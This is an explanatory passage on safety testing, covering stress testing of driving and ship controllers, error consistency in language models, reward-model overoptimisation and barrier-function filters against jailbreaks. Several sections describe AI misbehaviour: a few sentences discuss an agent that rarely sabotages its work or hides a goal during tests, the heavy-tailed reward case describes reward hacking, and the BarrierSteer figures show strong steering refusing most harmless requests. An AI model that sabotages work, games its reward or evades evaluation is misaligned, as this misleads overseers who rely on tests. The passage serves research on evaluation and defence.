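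minimise, over w, the smallest margin h(x(t)) during the run, subject to every smoothness limit holding throughout.

A negative value of h indicates a smooth failure. The simulator has to calculate h from the true positions, because the car's own estimate would hide a misplaced marking.

According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a typical lane-keeping test varies the road's length, curvature and number of turns, but failures often come from perception errors. Engineers should therefore also vary the lighting and the condition of the lane markings.

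*Falsification* is the search for a case that violates a formal requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, which can express conditions such as "always during the first 20 seconds". *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) explains how to score a run against such a requirement. The score, called *robustness*, is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For "always h ≥ 0", the robustness is the smallest value of h during the run. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

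The requirement "if the motion is smooth, the car stays in its lane" is equivalent to "the motion is not smooth, or the car stays in its lane". Its robustness is therefore

ρ = max(−ρ_smooth, ρ_safe).

To make the two parts comparable, let ρ_smooth be the smallest value of 1 − |jerk|/5 during the run, and let ρ_safe be the smallest value of h/0.85. Over five seconds, the half-degree drift has ρ_smooth = 1 and ρ_safe = −0.54, so ρ = −0.54 and the run counts as a smooth failure. A swerve over the line with a jerk of 28 m/s³ has ρ_smooth = −4.6, so ρ = 4.6 and the run does not count as a smooth failure.

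The size of ρ also guides the search. Suppose an error in the measured heading makes the car drift. In a three-second run, an error of 0.5 degrees leaves 6 cm of margin. This is a near miss, so the search tries a larger error, and at 0.6 degrees the car ends 9 cm over the line.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to choose each new test based on the signal names and the results of earlier runs. On a standard set of 21 requirements, their method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14. For six, it usually found a violation on the first attempt, before it had any results to learn from.

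Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures by having a reinforcement learning agent choose the disturbances (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). The agent receives a reward for causing a failure, a penalty based on how far it falls short of one, and the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so maximizing the total reward favors the most likely path to failure. The method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

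*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies stress testing to a ship's collision avoidance system. An agent steers two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. It loses reward for large changes of course, so it tends to produce gradual approaches, though large changes are still possible. The ship under test collided with one of the others in 68 of 100 traffic situations, all of which had also been used to train the agent. The avoidance system was deliberately simple and could respond to only one ship at a time, so the result is weak evidence about real ships.

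Sitorus and colleagues then changed the avoidance system to turn left instead of right, and collisions fell to 19, but after they retrained the agent on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 situations. Most of the apparent improvement came from testing with an agent trained against the old version. Engineers who change a controller therefore need to repeat the search, because replaying the old tests can make the change look much safer than it is.

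### When the search finds nothing

A search can also miss failures that another search would find. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, and in one of the ship scenarios only one of them found a collision, by using a sharper turn. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), letting the testing agents collaborate raised the number of collision scenarios found on a simulated highway from 14 to 52 per 100. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) found failures involving a car and a crossing pedestrian in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

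Focusing on the most dangerous situations is not enough either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that all four AI driving systems tested also failed outside the most critical cases, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in one or two types of scenario.

If 10,000 runs drawn at random from realistic driving conditions produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If each run lasts one minute at 30 m/s, that rate still allows a lane departure every 6,000 km. The calculation does not apply to a directed search, because its runs are not a random sample.

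A finite set of tests can prove safety if engineers know how fast the smallest margin can change between scenarios. In a five-second run, each degree of heading error changes the car's margin by at most 2.6 m. Testing errors from 0 to 0.3 degrees in steps of 0.02 degrees takes 16 runs, and every untested error in that range is within 0.01 degrees of a tested one. The margin can therefore be at most 2.6 cm smaller than in the nearest test. The smallest tested margin is 6 cm, so the car stays in its lane for every error in the range.

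Smoothness helps here because the proof needs fewer runs when the margin changes less between scenarios. But with ten uncertain quantities and 16 values for each, the same method needs about a trillion runs. The proof also covers only what the simulator represents. If the simulator has no faded lane markings, neither a search nor a complete grid of tests can show how the car would respond to them.

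## Steady and erratic errors in language models

A language model's errors, like a vehicle's, can be steady or erratic. The model may give the same wrong answer every time someone asks a question, or a different answer each time. Requiring the model to be consistent restricts only the erratic errors, much as a jerk limit restricts only abrupt motion.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians split the average squared error of a repeated prediction into two parts:

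error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance from the average prediction to the target. The variance is the average squared distance from each prediction to the average prediction.

Suppose a language model writes code, and an automatic test scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The target is 1. If each attempt fails with probability p, the average score is 1 − p, so bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Their sum is p, the failure rate.

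| How often the code fails | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The share in the last column is always 1 − p, which is the chance that a second attempt would pass.

Requiring a model to produce the same result every time means requiring zero variance. A model that always fails meets this requirement, just as a controller that holds the wheels straight meets any action-rate limit.

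Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the model that fails half the time, averaging 32 attempts cuts the error from 0.50 to about 0.26, nearly all of it bias. A majority vote can make a model more consistent but less accurate, because it turns variance into bias. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over 15 attempts is right only 21% of the time.

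### The Hot Mess study

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal consistently, and suggested that it might be a "hot mess" instead. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this with *error-incoherence*, which is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the error summed over all questions. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

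They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they prompted the model with ten different sets of worked examples and took three answers for each set.

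For the software repairs, the error was the squared one described above, averaged over the tests that the code should pass. For multiple choice, the main version used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The bias term is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average prediction, and the variance term is the average divergence between that average prediction and the individual predictions. Squared error gave similar results.

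Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and with the number of actions in every model and task. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. This controls for difficulty but does not establish that long reasoning causes the incoherence. For some questions, there may be a short plausible argument for only one option but long plausible arguments for several, whichever model is answering.

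Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that descends step by step to the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to head toward the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

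### What the ratio leaves out

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. If so, erratic failure is worth reducing in its own right. A rerun or an independent check can catch an error that a second attempt would probably not repeat, provided the check comes before the model does something irreversible. In a test with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers reduced the variance as theory predicts, but averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

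The published criticism is mostly about what follows from the ratio. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but this doesn't measure how much damage the remaining bias could do. The post also objects that the results on model size tend to contradict the paper's emphasis. With Gemma 3, another model family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In a reply below the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised summary describes the relationship with model size as inconsistent and the finding about length as the most robust.

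The coding example takes the criticism further. An agent might sabotage its work in the same way in one run out of a hundred and otherwise work perfectly. If sabotage scores 0 and good work scores 1, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.99, because 99 of 100 reruns would go well. The measure would class the agent as almost purely erratic even though all its failures are identical. The post's complaint that the paper assumes away deceptive models is too strong, since a model that pursued a hidden goal in most test runs would register as biased. But a model that did so rarely would register as erratic, and one that never did so during tests would not register at all.

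The ratio also depends on having the right target. Hägele and colleagues split the bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. The Tesla at Mountain View had a fault similar to the second kind in its final seconds, when it steered accurately between the wrong two lines. Hägele and colleagues believe this second part was negligible in their tasks, but expect it to dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly, because the other errors shrink as models improve. They therefore conclude that research on badly specified goals matters relatively more, and their critics might agree.

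### Agreement among wrong answers

In newer measurements, language models' wrong answers often agree with one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. It used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so the weights were the same in both modes. With the larger model, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.49 on a mathematics benchmark and from 0.61 to 0.74 on hard science questions. The rate rose in all ten comparisons.

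This is compatible with the Hot Mess result, although it looks like the opposite. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with each other, whereas error-incoherence also counts the reruns that come out right. A model can alternate more between right and wrong answers even as its wrong answers converge on a single one. Althoubi also compares reasoning switched on with reasoning switched off, while the Hot Mess study mainly compares longer reasoning with shorter.

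When a model repeats the same wrong answer across attempts, a majority vote can select it. This did little harm in practice, because reasoning also made the set of problems that the model usually got wrong 2.7 times smaller. On the mathematics benchmark, voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

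Asking several models does not solve the problem if they share a bias. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that among models with similar medical knowledge, the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes, which should worry anyone who selects models for consistency. This association holds between models, so it does not establish that making a given model more consistent would make it worse.

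Language models also still fail erratically. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the success rate on that task, and averaged the scores over tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that fails every time (q = 0) gets a perfect score of 1, so consistency should be read alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

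### Limits per update and in total

The difference between limiting each step and limiting the total distance also matters in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure for learning from human feedback. People rank a model's outputs, a second network, the *reward model*, learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn more reward. The language model's policy, π(y|x), is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

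A widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits each update by clipping the ratio

π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, often with ε = 0.2. (In language models the clip applies to each token, the word or part of a word that the model produces at each step. It removes the incentive to go further but does not strictly forbid it.) After each round of updates, the new policy becomes the old one and the limit starts again from there. Suppose a response begins with a probability of one in a million, and every round raises it by the permitted 20%. After 72 rounds, the model gives that response half the time. The car in the half-degree drift crossed the marking in the same way, without ever exceeding its limit per step.

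Developers therefore often add a penalty on the total distance from a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The reference stays fixed, so small steps add up. In the example, the divergence has reached about 6.2 by the time the response takes half the probability.

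This is still a penalty, not a hard limit. The best policy under it is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million response gets half the probability if its reward exceeds every other response's by 0.1 × ln(10⁶) ≈ 1.4. If the reward model overrates the response by that much, training will favour it despite the penalty.

Whether the penalty is enough depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if large errors are common enough (a *heavy-tailed* distribution), some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. For example, suppose the probability that the reward exceeds t is 1/t². The reference model then gives responses with a reward above a million with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that gives such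 responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average reward by about 2,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, so the penalty is tiny. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, the same shift would produce a divergence of about 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with the harmless, light-tailed case. This is moderately reassuring about the reward models of 2024, but they warn that later sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

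Even a strictly enforced limit on the model's total distance from the reference model would not make it safe. A policy identical to the reference model has zero divergence and makes the same consistent errors.

### Barrier conditions for text

Some researchers have applied the barrier condition to text directly, which requires a state, an action and a margin. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, made the first attempt, and they set out the method more fully in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025). The state is the text so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. For the goal of writing positive text, the margin h is a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". The filter permits a token t after the text x only if

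h(x followed by t) ≥ γh(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the margin is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the next token must leave a margin of at least 0.54. The filter sets the probability of tokens that would fall below this to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It can therefore block a token that keeps the text positive but makes it much less positive.

The classifier learned to judge whole texts, so it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". The filter may also reject a sentence that starts with a criticism and ends with a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue reduce the second problem by judging several tokens at once.

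In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the model instead. The state is the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes at each token. The action is a shift of this list, and the margin is computed by a network trained to separate hidden states in harmful responses from those in harmless ones. They tested the method on new harmful requests, disguised with nine attack methods used in training. They also tested it against an attack that was not used in training and that adapts to the defended model.

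| Model | Success of the nine known attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% |

These are large improvements with little loss of performance for most of the models, although Qwen2's score on a school mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%. Stronger steering reduced the adaptive attack's success rate against Qwen2 to about 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests.

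The theorem behind the method guarantees that each correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned margin, under a simplified model of how the hidden state changes over one token. An attack that still succeeds half the time does not contradict this guarantee, because the theorem does not cover whether the learned margin detects harmful text. Tran and colleagues state this limitation.

A third approach is more mathematical and further from a working system. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats the passage through the network's layers as continuous time and the tokens' internal representations as the state. It proves that a filter that controls only the first token can use any function that meets mild assumptions as a control barrier function. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a result of this kind holds for a toxicity classifier with almost every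 choice of the model's weights. This generality is mathematically convenient, but it means that a poor toxicity score can qualify as a control barrier function as easily as a good one.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, address another weakness. The ordinary condition lets text approach the toxicity threshold as closely as it likes, as it let the drifting car settle 7 mm from the line. They use a function such as

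V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which becomes infinite when the margin h falls to a chosen clearance ε. Keeping V finite keeps h above ε. They also bound the effect of replacing the toxicity classifier with a smoother one that the filter can differentiate. If the two scores never differ by more than η, the original classifier keeps a margin of at least ε − η.

The calculation is the same as moving the lane edge inward by 0.3 m to allow for a misplaced marking. But η covers only the difference between two classifiers. The difference between a classifier's score and what readers would find harmful has no comparable bound, and an attacker looks for the texts where it is greatest. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the idealised model and the score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model.

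Reachability methods try to intervene before the text comes close to being harmful. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) criticises earlier control methods for reacting late or using too little of the model's state, and applies reachability analysis to the hidden states to detect unsafe continuations early. Its value function has the same weakness as a learned barrier, since it can predict only the harms that its margin represents.

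*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains safety filters for AI agents on outcomes instead of judgements about text, using reinforcement learning in simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks. When an agent proposes an unsafe action, the filter replaces it with a safer one instead of refusing. In these tests, the filters did better on both safety and task performance than guardrails that flag and block outputs. The filters need a simulator that reliably registers harm, which the paper calls an open challenge for many kinds of agent, and each filter works for only one fixed definition of safety.
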